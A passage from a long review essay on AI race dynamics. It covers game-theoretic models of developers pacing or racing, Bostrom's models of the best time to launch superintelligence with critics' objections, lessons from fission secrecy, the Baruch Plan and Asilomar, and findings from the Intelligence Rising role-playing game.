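The middle range is the most interesting for policy. Both firms would prefer that both pace, but neither can bring that about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340 instead of the 0.345 it would get by racing, so it keeps racing. But if each firm expects the other to pace, neither gains by racing. An agreement could work in this range merely by changing what the firms expect. Below the lower boundary, an agreement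 would need an outside enforcer, because either firm would gain by breaking it.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the two boundaries to 0.1 and 0.2, so firms would pace even if the danger were much smaller. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If firms can see each other's models only after a delay, a firm that secretly races for six months, with g at 0.5, gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. In the middle range, pacing may survive only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten it.

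Armstrong and colleagues concluded that knowledge of rivals' abilities tends to be dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh conclude that it helps. They disagree because their models differ in when a competitor gets this knowledge. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team learns its rival's ability just before making its only choice, so it can use the knowledge only to decide how much risk to take. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can respond if a rival speeds up, and the prospect of that response deters cheating. Transparency about capabilities should therefore help most when the parties have already agreed how to respond if one of them cheats.

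Even good monitoring isn't enough if firms doubt each other's rationality. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that stopping is permanent and that a rival may be a "crazy type" that will never stop. When each firm is confident that the other is rational, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small. But even when both are known to be rational and can watch each other perfectly, they may go further than a single firm would, because each can keep expecting the other to stop soon.

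Several other models reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about what developers give up for safety or gain by waiting. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects reaching AGI to do the firm more harm than good. Mergers can therefore make the world safer in some settings, but they also concentrate power.

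In other models, a competitor that waits learns how to reduce the danger. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a moderately hostile state that is behind will hold off on using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, this line of work also finds that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. A longer American lead over China could therefore lower or raise the risk, depending on how badly each government would take losing. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) point out that companies may even wait too long, letting a rival take the risks of experimenting and then learning from the results.

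Competitors can also make a deal in which the leader shares some technical discoveries and the laggard gives up one dangerous technology in return, as in Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022). Such a deal can be self-enforcing because each side loses something valuable by leaving it. But when the rewards for being ahead are high, it works only if the gap between the two is neither too wide nor too narrow.

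### Warnings that speed up rivals

Evidence that AI is dangerous could lead firms to slow down, since they act on the danger they believe in. But *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) shows how publishing such evidence can make a rival speed up. In the paper's model, a laboratory finds proof that its AI has a dangerous capability. Publishing the proof lets defenders act, for example by patching vulnerable software, but it also suggests to a rival that it is falling behind, because dangerous capabilities are more common in advanced projects. Laboratories with valuable leads lose most if the rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often.

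In Ding's numerical example, 70% of the laboratories with such proof are advanced, and a rival will speed up if it thinks the chance of facing an advanced one is above 60%. With a moderate reward for reporting, 18% of the advanced laboratories and 28% of the others publish their proof as a warning. The rival speeds up after 61% of these warnings, and the overall chance of an accident falls slightly. With a larger reward, the shares that publish rise to 33% and 50%, but the rival speeds up after every warning, and an accident becomes more likely than if nobody could issue warnings.

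In this model, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk if laboratories get no outside reward for giving them. A laboratory that accepts the burden of reporting and being chased, purely to prevent an accident, must expect its warning to prevent more harm than the chase adds. This argument assumes that the accident would harm the laboratory too. It fails if a warning protects the laboratory's own customers while the chase endangers everyone else.

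At the moderate reward, adding a confidential channel to defenders alongside public warnings cuts the share of public warnings that provoke a rival from 61% to 8%. It also makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large, even though the channel reaches fewer defenders. The changes in accident risk are all well under a percentage point and follow from numbers that Ding chose, so the direction of the effect matters more than its size. Ding also assumes that the rival can still catch up; if the lead were too large to close, the same news would discourage it.

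### What the models leave out

Most of these models have two identical players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) does too, but it acknowledges that the real race may have many players, including private companies and smaller states. It also treats the speed of safety learning as given, although a developer can hire more safety researchers to increase it.

The value of the prize is another assumption in these models. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly in even the racers' selfish interests. If that is right, telling them so should help, and it would take little effort. But in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms race past the critical point even though they know the prize is bad, so knowing this may not be enough to stop anyone.

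Bostrom names the movement of staff between companies as an important way that ideas spread. The race models leave this out. In them, a firm's abilities are fixed or grow only through its own work. Such leaks make a lead less valuable, which weakens the reason to cut corners to get one. They also shorten the lead of a careful developer, leaving the developer less time to stop and test.

Emery-Xu and colleagues mention espionage only as a way of learning how capable a rival is. Theft of a model's weights is worse because it gives the thief the capability itself. In the version of the race where everyone knows everyone's ability, the leader's safety level depends entirely on its lead, so a theft that cut the lead to zero would also cut the leader's safety level to zero. A developer that plans to use its lead for safety work therefore has to protect its weights first.

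The most doubtful assumption is probably that making AI safer always slows its development. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Stafford's line of work treats safety and research progress as complements, so that investing in one makes the other more worthwhile. Developers already have a commercial reason to make such improvements, such as getting models to follow instructions more reliably. The difficult cases are precautions that do slow development.

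Even there, a method that only partly reduced how much safety lowers a team's score would help a lot. Halving the reduction, so that the score became c − s/2, would affect the race exactly as doubling µ would. For two fully hostile teams that start at µ = 1, the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to zero if neither team knew either team's ability, from 67% to 33% if each knew only its own, and from 67% to 42% if each knew both. All the teams would need the method, which is another reason to publish it.

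## Models of the best time to build and release superintelligence

Unlike race models, which describe how rivals behave, another group of models is used to work out when a single decision-maker, acting for everybody, should launch superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease, and a well-designed superintelligence might cure both. Waiting makes the launch safer, but more people die in the meantime.

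The paper counts only the interests of people who are already alive and leaves future generations for later work. Many of its results depend on that choice, which has also prompted most of the criticism.

### Launching now or never

The simplest version compares launching immediately with never launching. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching with a chance x of killing everyone raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means

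x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%.

This figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good. The comparison also leaves out the option of launching later, when the risk is lower.

### How long to wait for safety

In the next version, safety work cuts the chance of catastrophe by a fixed proportion each year. Until the launch, everyone has a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year (m₀); after a successful launch it is 1 in 1,400 (m₁). If r is the continuous rate at which the risk shrinks, people's expected remaining life is longest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

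(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the threshold is 18.6%. At that threshold, another year of work would lower the risk by about 2 percentage points. This gain is roughly equal to the loss from waiting, because 2.5% of people would die during the year and about four-fifths of them would have survived a launch. The best wait is 8 months if the risk starts at 20% and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%.

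Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. With a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is 1.7 years if safety work removes 90% of the risk each year, because the job is soon done. If it removes only 1% a year, the model recommends launching at once, because waiting achieves so little. Waits of decades appear only when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow. At 95% and 1% a year, the formula gives 31 years. (The table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* prints 14.3 years, apparently a slip, as that is the answer for 80%.)

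The model probably overstates the harm of a short wait. It assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the world's population a year, because most people are young and most deaths come in old age. Using that lower rate in the formula reduces the threshold from 18.6% to about 6% and lengthens the best wait when the initial risk is 20% from 8 months to around a decade. These estimates are rough because people's death rates rise as they age, but the change is larger than those from most of Bostrom's own refinements.

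### Discounting, quality of life and the worst off

Bostrom then adds other things people might care about. The table shows their effect when safety work removes 10% of the risk each year. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Version | Risk at which to launch | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count 3% less per year | 15.1% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
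| Life after launch is twice as good | 24.7% | None | 6.7 years |
| Extra years matter less in a longer life | 18–21% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting delays the launch because most of the benefits lie centuries away, while the danger is immediate. But if life after launch would be much better, discounting brings the launch forward, since an impatient person wants the improvement soon. A better life after launch also strengthens the case against waiting, but only up to a point. With 3% discounting, even an infinitely good life would not justify launching at a risk above 34%, because waiting would still improve people's chances of reaching it.

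The last row accounts for people's aversion to risk. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, even though it would leave their life expectancy unchanged.

The best date also differs from person to person. Under the formula that counts only years of life, someone who expects to live another 10 years should accept a launch once the risk falls to 48%, while someone who expects another 60 should wait until it falls to 13%. If the risk starts at 50%, the first person would wait 4 months and the second almost 13 years. People who are poor or miserable have less to lose, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off (a "prioritarian" policy) usually favours an earlier launch.

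That changes if years beyond about 70 add little to a life. The old would then gain little from an early launch while the young would risk a great deal, so the best launch date would be much later. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that old age seems less worth having mainly because of illness and loneliness. Even now, more than two-thirds of hospital patients over 80 in one study would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

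### Going fast, then pausing

Because nobody can launch superintelligence today, Bostrom separates the time it takes to develop AGI from any deliberate pause between having it and deploying it widely. Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Once they have it, they can test it under controlled conditions, see how it fails as they gradually raise its abilities, and use it to speed up their own work. He expects safety progress to be rapid at first, then slow as researchers solve the easier problems.

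In his scenarios, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after AGI is ready, then 25% a year for a year, 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. If a system has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe at the start, that chance would fall to 35% after 3.6 months and 26% after 1.3 years. Five more years at the 5% rate would only lower it to 20%.

Suppose AGI is five years away, safety work removes 5% of the risk each year until then, and a launch today would carry a 50% risk. The best pause between building AGI and launching it is then 1.3 years. If the decision-maker could also speed up development, the best strategy in the model would be to build AGI immediately and still pause for 1.3 years, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Five years of work beforehand would remove 23% of the risk, whereas 1.3 years with the finished system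 would remove 48%.

The argument for a late pause is plausible, and resembles Amodei's case for studying current models rather than those of 2023. But the length of the pause depends mostly on the assumptions. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* recommends a pause in 44 of the 56 combinations of scenario and starting risk in its main table. In 32 of those 44, the pause ends exactly when one of the assumed periods of faster progress ends. If the burst of progress were assumed to last three years, many of the recommended pauses would also last three years.

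The model also treats loss of control as a risk only at launch. But researchers would be running the finished system throughout the pause, and Stix and colleagues worry about this kind of internal use. Rushing to AGI also leaves governments less time to train inspectors or agree on rules, which the model omits because it counts only technical safety work.

Someone also has to recognise the right moment to pause. In *Import AI 445*, Jack Clark of Anthropic says critics might compare a late pause to catching a falling knife, where grabbing too early or too late is harmful. Pausing too early is the less serious mistake, because a developer can usually pause again, though it may find less support the second time.

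Tests could better inform the timing. In another version of the model, Bostrom assumes that nobody knows how dangerous the system is. Its risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%. The system fails a test with a probability equal to its risk at that moment. Passing a test at the start would lower the average estimate of the risk from 50% to about 20%, and failing would raise it to about 80%. Such tests can expose a very dangerous system but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

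With tests, the best plan is a rule for responding to results rather than a fixed launch date. In one scenario, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raise the risk. People are better off on average in both scenarios, but the benefit disappears if the developer would launch regardless of the results.

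### How a pause could do harm

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again. An exemption for national security might move AI research into the military, with less oversight and a greater risk of coups. If chips and algorithms kept improving while developers trained no new models, AI capabilities could jump suddenly when the pause ended. A temporary ban could also become permanent, especially if whoever is in charge at the time is always healthy enough to prefer waiting.

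He does not estimate how likely any of these possibilities is. Several depend on how governments design the pause. For example, limiting research as well as training would reduce the jump after the pause, but would be harder to enforce.

He most favors a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new bureaucracy and ends on its own when a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer but brings more of the dangers on his list. A strict worldwide ban could stop development from moving elsewhere, but it is the most likely to become permanent and might require oppressive enforcement.

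Today's leads might be long enough for the 3.6-month pause but not for the 1.3-year pause recommended most often in the main table. No company could wait that long unless its rivals agreed to wait too. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both could suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle. So even a model that favours reaching AGI quickly implies that rivals need agreements, and that these must be ready before AGI is.

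### Objections to counting only people now alive

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum that hosted it, objected that the same reasoning would have justified earlier generations in gambling everything on tiny chances of immortality, and that humanity might have died out long ago as a result. He also argued that existing people do care about what happens after their deaths, citing policies on climate change and nuclear waste.

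Bostrom replied that he considers this only one part of a sensible moral view, not the right view all things considered, and that his earlier papers had worked out what follows from caring about future generations. He also thinks that governments act more as if they cared about current citizens than about everyone who might ever live. That is probably true, but it doesn't answer Habryka's objection, because a government can care much more about its current citizens and still consider human extinction far worse than the deaths of everyone then alive.

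Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom lets the probability of catastrophe represent the expected share of people who die. If we only add up life-years, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then no worse than killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live 1,400 years. Most people would find the certain killing monstrous, but it would leave survivors who could have descendants. Anyone who cares at all about humanity's future therefore has a reason to think the gamble is even worse.

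He answers that the 97% test shows only when launching raises life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. He adds that deliberately killing some people may be wrong in a way that letting a technology proceed is not, and that it would leave the survivors and the dead very unequal. These points may explain why the killing is worse than the calculation implies, but they don't show that launching at such a risk is acceptable. The same difficulty arises at the lower risks allowed in his later versions.

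The model also leaves out much that living people want for themselves. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, gave as examples happy lives for their children, a world that does not end and a world they can understand. Bostrom thinks that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because people who would delay superintelligence for their grandchildren's sake have grandchildren who would speed it up for theirs. That argument works only for relatives who are already alive. Other commenters pointed out that superintelligence might leave most people alive but at the mercy of whoever controls it, an outcome the model does not include.

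The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström makes the harshest criticism in *Full speed ahead!* He thinks most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life. He argues that launching would then override their wishes, so a solid majority of the world's population should consent first. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. In the online exchange, Bostrom compared his analysis to advice for a patient who still makes the final decision, but there is no comparable procedure for eight billion people to make this one.

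Häggström also calls the restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom promote a reckless conclusion and disown it when challenged. Bostrom writes that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, but he also writes, without that qualification, that surgery is the appropriate analogy, so the complaint has some force. Häggström is less fair in stressing that launching immediately is sometimes optimal in the model at a 95% risk, since this happens only if further safety work would achieve nothing.

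### Economic growth and future generations

The economist Charles Jones has studied a similar choice between economic growth and safety in two models, which Bostrom summarises. The first, from 2016, treats safety as a luxury good. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives but another year of life remains valuable, so a rich society may do best to slow its growth for the sake of safety. In the second, from 2024, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If AI also lowers death rates, the planner should accept much more risk.

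A simplified calculation with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose that a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in it, and that a gamble would either kill everyone or permanently multiply consumption. If each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last (logarithmic utility), people should accept up to a 28% risk of death for ten times their present consumption, and up to 54% for a thousand times. If the value of extra consumption fades faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2), the limits are 13% and 14%, because beyond a certain point more wealth adds too little value to justify more risk.

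In Bostrom's model, the benefit of superintelligence is mostly extra life. According to the health studies he uses, the value of each additional year of life falls much more slowly than the value of additional income. This explains much of the difference between his results and those of a model based on income alone. His case also depends on the claim that superintelligence would bring very long lives. If medicine could do the same without it, people would lose much less by waiting. In one scenario where AGI is ready now and carries a 50% risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if death rates before launch have already fallen as far as superintelligence would reduce them.

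Bostrom also cites a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which faster growth can increase the chance of long-run survival. In the model, humanity is rich enough to build devastating technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection, and faster growth shortens this dangerous period.

A model by Binder (2021), which Bostrom also describes, gives weight to future generations by maximising humanity's chance of survival. Individual deaths are no longer a reason to launch sooner, but the risk that something else destroys humanity first is. If this background risk has a yearly rate λ, and the risk from AI shrinks at a constant rate r, the best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to λ/(λ + r). With a background risk of 0.1% a year and safety work that removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year, the threshold is 0.9%, compared with 18.6% in Bostrom's simplest timing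 model. A background risk of 1% a year would raise the threshold to 8.7%.

### What decides the answer

Whether to count future generations matters more than any other value judgement in these models, but how much it matters depends on how fast safety improves. The table shows how long it is best to wait if the starting risk is 50%. The last column also assumes a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year.

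| AI risk removed each year | To maximise the life expectancy of people now alive | To maximise humanity's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 170 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 8.4 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 3.1 years |

If safety work progresses quickly, people who disagree about whether to count future generations can still support similar pauses. If it progresses slowly, someone who counts only people alive now would launch today, while someone who also counts those not yet born would wait for generations. Amodei's hope for an extra year or two belongs near the bottom of the table, and Lifland's expectation of a much longer slowdown belongs further up. Nobody has measured the rate of safety progress, and it might not stay constant.

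Even a modest concern for the future can make it best to launch much later. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, if the risk of catastrophe at launch starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, launching after 9.4 years gives people now alive the longest expected lives. If they were willing to give up a tenth of those expected years, they could wait 19.6 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 6%.

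## What past technologies and crisis exercises suggest

In a model, a decision-maker who finds that waiting is best can simply wait, but real people have to notice the danger, persuade others of it and keep an agreement together while rivals carry on working. Physicists, diplomats and biologists have tried to do this with dangerous new technologies, and their attempts are some of the best evidence about how it might go with AI. More recently, several groups have had people act out an AI race to see what they would do.

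Both sides of the AI debate draw on nuclear history. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. People who want limits on AI are more interested in the attempts to prevent or contain the bomb.

### Fission research, 1939 to 1940

The physicist Leo Szilard began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933. In these reactions, a particle strikes an atom, which releases more particles, which strike more atoms. By 1935 he was proposing that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Senior British physicists thought that his chain reaction would not work and that secrecy was alien to science. Szilard feared that many people would think action was premature "until it will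 be too late to take any action".

In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart (1976) reconstructed what happened next from letters and interviews. In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, heard that uranium atoms could be split. The key question was now whether each split released enough neutrons to cause further splits. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret. "Nuts!" said Fermi. Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

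On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was doing similar experiments, and told him to expect a cable if the Americans decided to stop publishing. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later and didn't mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, so the French assumed Szilard had dropped the idea. In March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, and within days Fermi reluctantly agreed to hold back Columbia's papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose a wider scheme. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to prove who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support,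 as did a group in Washington that was also working on fission. Szilard's circle also brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all the important American papers.

The French refused. They thought a bomb was many years away, which was true of the only kind anyone had yet imagined, one that needed tons of natural uranium. They doubted that everyone would keep to a pact whose only visible backers were two refugees, and if others published first, the French might lose the credit and the money to develop nuclear power. They also believed, wrongly, that an American press release had already revealed the main result.

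On 7 April they sent *Nature* an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). After the estimate appeared on 22 April, scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research. Weart thinks Szilard came very close to succeeding.

Physicists could still keep other findings secret after the chain reaction became public. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing neutrons inside a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the measurement secret, but a senior colleague eventually persuaded him. German physicists later got the same measurement wrong, ruled out carbon and relied on deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks publishing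 Fermi's measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

That April, an admiral attending a government committee suggested to Szilard that the scientists censor themselves if they thought it necessary. In June, as France was falling, the physicist Gregory Breit organized this self-censorship. He persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them, and promised authors that their work would eventually appear with its original date. Within a few weeks, Breit's committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement.

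Frontier AI resembles fission in 1939 in some ways. A handful of groups make most of the important discoveries, and each expects a rival to make the next one first if it holds back. The French physicists who refused to stop publishing had much the same reasons as an AI company has today for not holding back. But Szilard had to persuade scientists who published openly to keep their results secret, while AI companies already keep most of their methods secret for commercial reasons. The harder task now is to persuade them not to use what they have discovered.

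AI also has no real equivalent of Breit's committee, because a company can build a more capable model without sending anything to a journal. It probably has no equivalent of the carbon figure either. A single measurement held up the German programme for years, but AI companies are only months apart and often find the same methods independently. Secrecy can also alert a rival. Soviet physicists guessed that the Americans had a bomb project when well-known names disappeared from the journals.

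### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet bomb

People were proposing ways to control the atomic bomb before it was built. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start negotiating. Bohr left the second meeting believing he had impressed Roosevelt, but according to Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Roosevelt mainly came away thinking that Bohr might be a security risk.

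Zaidi and Dafoe describe seven proposals made between July 1944 and June 1946. The most detailed was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, largely the work of Robert Oppenheimer and a few other consultants. They didn't think inspections alone would work, so under their plan a United Nations authority would own all the raw material for bombs and run every dangerous plant itself. It would spread the plants among several countries so that none would be far ahead if the arrangement broke down. The United States would give up its bombs only at the end.

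Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American position, and Baruch rewrote it, partly because he refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's plan. His version, presented on 14 June 1946, began with a survey of Soviet resources and promised violators swift punishment that no country could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons and destroying all existing ones within three months. Countries would consider how to ensure compliance only after that, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Energy Department history.

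Each government wanted the other to take the first risk. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were that the Americans didn't know how far its research had got or how much uranium it had. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to disclose both at the start, while the United States kept making bombs. Gromyko wanted the Americans to disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own bomb.

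On 30 December 1946, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted Baruch's principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The vote made no difference, because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. American officials had already given up hope of an agreement by mid-1946 and were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Soviet files in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin followed the talks closely, though he didn't necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

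Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure had more than enough causes. Stalin had been fully committed to building a bomb since August 1945. Many American officials saw no hurry because they expected the American monopoly to last for years. One war plan assumed that it would probably last until 1956, even though two of the government's senior science advisers had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

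The two sides also faced a problem that better diplomacy might not have solved. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to bomb. The Soviet Union had reason to worry, because several American generals and newspaper columnists, as well as the philosopher Bertrand Russell, called for attacking it or threatening war before it had nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that a strike would have been more likely if the Americans had known how quickly the Soviet programme was progressing. This fits the race models in which rivals behave more dangerously when they know the race is close.

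The best chance to negotiate over nuclear weapons was probably in 1944, when Bohr urged it. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had a bomb yet, and telling Stalin about the project would have done little harm because his spies had already told him. But the two governments would still have had to agree on inspections, and nobody knows whether starting earlier would have made that easier.

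Limiting AI looks harder than limiting nuclear weapons in several respects. Governments owned the early nuclear industry, which had little commercial value, whereas private companies develop AI and a great deal of money depends on it. By 1946 people had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, and AI has had no comparable demonstration of its dangers. More nuclear weapons add little to a country's security once it can reliably retaliate, while Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. Checking compliance is also harder, because although large data centres are about as easy to spot as uranium plants, an inspector who finds one still has to work out what the chips are computing.

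The balance of power favours a deal more now than it did in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think a fair bargain would have been easier to find then if the United States and the Soviet Union had been equally strong. America's lead over China in AI is short, so these two countries are much closer to equality. Under a deal on AI, both governments could give up roughly the same things at the same time.

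### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after other scientists asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped. Two years later Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues showed how to put spliced DNA, called recombinant DNA, into bacteria by a method that many laboratories could copy. At that point nobody had been hurt, and scientists did not know whether the danger was real.

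Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science* in July 1974. They asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and splicing in DNA from animal viruses. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much American biology, to consider drawing up guidelines. As far as anyone knows, researchers respected the pause.

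The pause on certain recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with rules. They matched the strictness of the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment and advised against the most dangerous ones. Some work would require weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory. The NIH turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines for the research it funded in June 1976, and began relaxing them within three years as the feared hazards did not appear.

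This is close to what Collingridge recommended. The scientists acted before they had proof, the delay did them little harm, and they could easily loosen the rules later. They also acted before an industry existed that might object. Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first companies to use the technique, in 1976. Berg pointed out in *Nature* in 2008 that most of the scientists involved had worked for public institutions, so they could speak without worrying about an employer's commercial interests.

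AI researchers had a comparable opportunity perhaps ten or fifteen years ago. Like the biologists, the people who build AI were among the first to warn about it, and they still understand it better than most regulators. But nearly all frontier research now takes place inside companies, and no single funder has as much influence over them as the NIH had over biologists. The pause proposed in the 1974 letter also left scientists free to do almost any other experiment, whereas a pause in training would stop a frontier company from doing the work its investors are paying for.

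The pause also did not bind everyone who mattered. Asilomar's organisers left biological weapons off the agenda, and in the same years the Soviet Union was secretly setting up a programme to develop them using the new genetics.

These are only three cases, and people remember them because they were dramatic. Hindsight can also make a single telegram or one man's vanity look decisive. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore advise readers to learn more from how the participants reasoned and reacted than from the outcome. The cases also differ in whether people could recover what they gave up, which seems important. The physicists who delayed publication at Breit's request knew they would get credit for their discoveries later, and the biologists expected to resume their experiments, but Stalin could never have taken back what a survey of his uranium revealed. AI developers may likewise accept a limit more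 readily if they can recover what they give up should the agreement fail.

### Acting out an AI race

The best-documented AI exercise is a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024, typically with 8 to 12 players. At least 39 included people who worked on AI or its governance, or were training to.

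The players form four teams, usually the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn represents about two years. In a turn, a team can invent and take two political actions and chooses which AI projects its researchers will work on, and it can do either in secret. The facilitator then resolves all the moves together, taking into account each team's diplomatic, military and cyber power. Eventually a team may be able to deploy "radically transformative AI", roughly what others call AGI. A dice roll helps determine whether that AI is safe.

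In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy such a system the chance to wait because of safety concerns, but no team ever waited. This counts against Bostrom's plan to build AGI quickly and pause just before launch. Some groups did agree to pause before anyone had built the system, and those games often went better. Anthropic's recent delay also came before the model was built, since it postponed training.

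Theft was among the most common events. Teams that had led for most of a game often discovered near the end that a rival had stolen their model weights or research secrets. In quite a few games the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI, usually by hacking but sometimes with troops, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. The attackers were usually behind and feared living under whatever system the winner built. In the late 1940s, by contrast, the Americans were ahead when they talked about attacking a rival before it caught up.

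Players rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the technology together. When they did, the facilitator told each team how hard cheating would be under the inspections the teams had set up, then asked it privately whether it would comply or cheat. Usually at least one major team cheated. Agreements that players rushed through at the end tended to collapse. In the games that ended well, teams usually spent several turns building trust and then agreed to a treaty with strong verification. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also came to think that a deal often has to guarantee that the losing countries can keep their governments and values.

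Some of these results come partly from the rules. The designers deliberately set the game up so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early. We therefore learn little from the fact that governments usually reacted too late, or that global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10, typically fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. The same three people helped design the game, ran it, judged the players' moves and wrote up the lessons. They filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from their memory.

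The players weren't very representative either. Most were young, well educated and from Europe or North America, and they were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. So the finding that the Chinese team tended to be steadier than the American one and at least as careful about safety is better evidence of how Westerners imagine China than of how China would behave.

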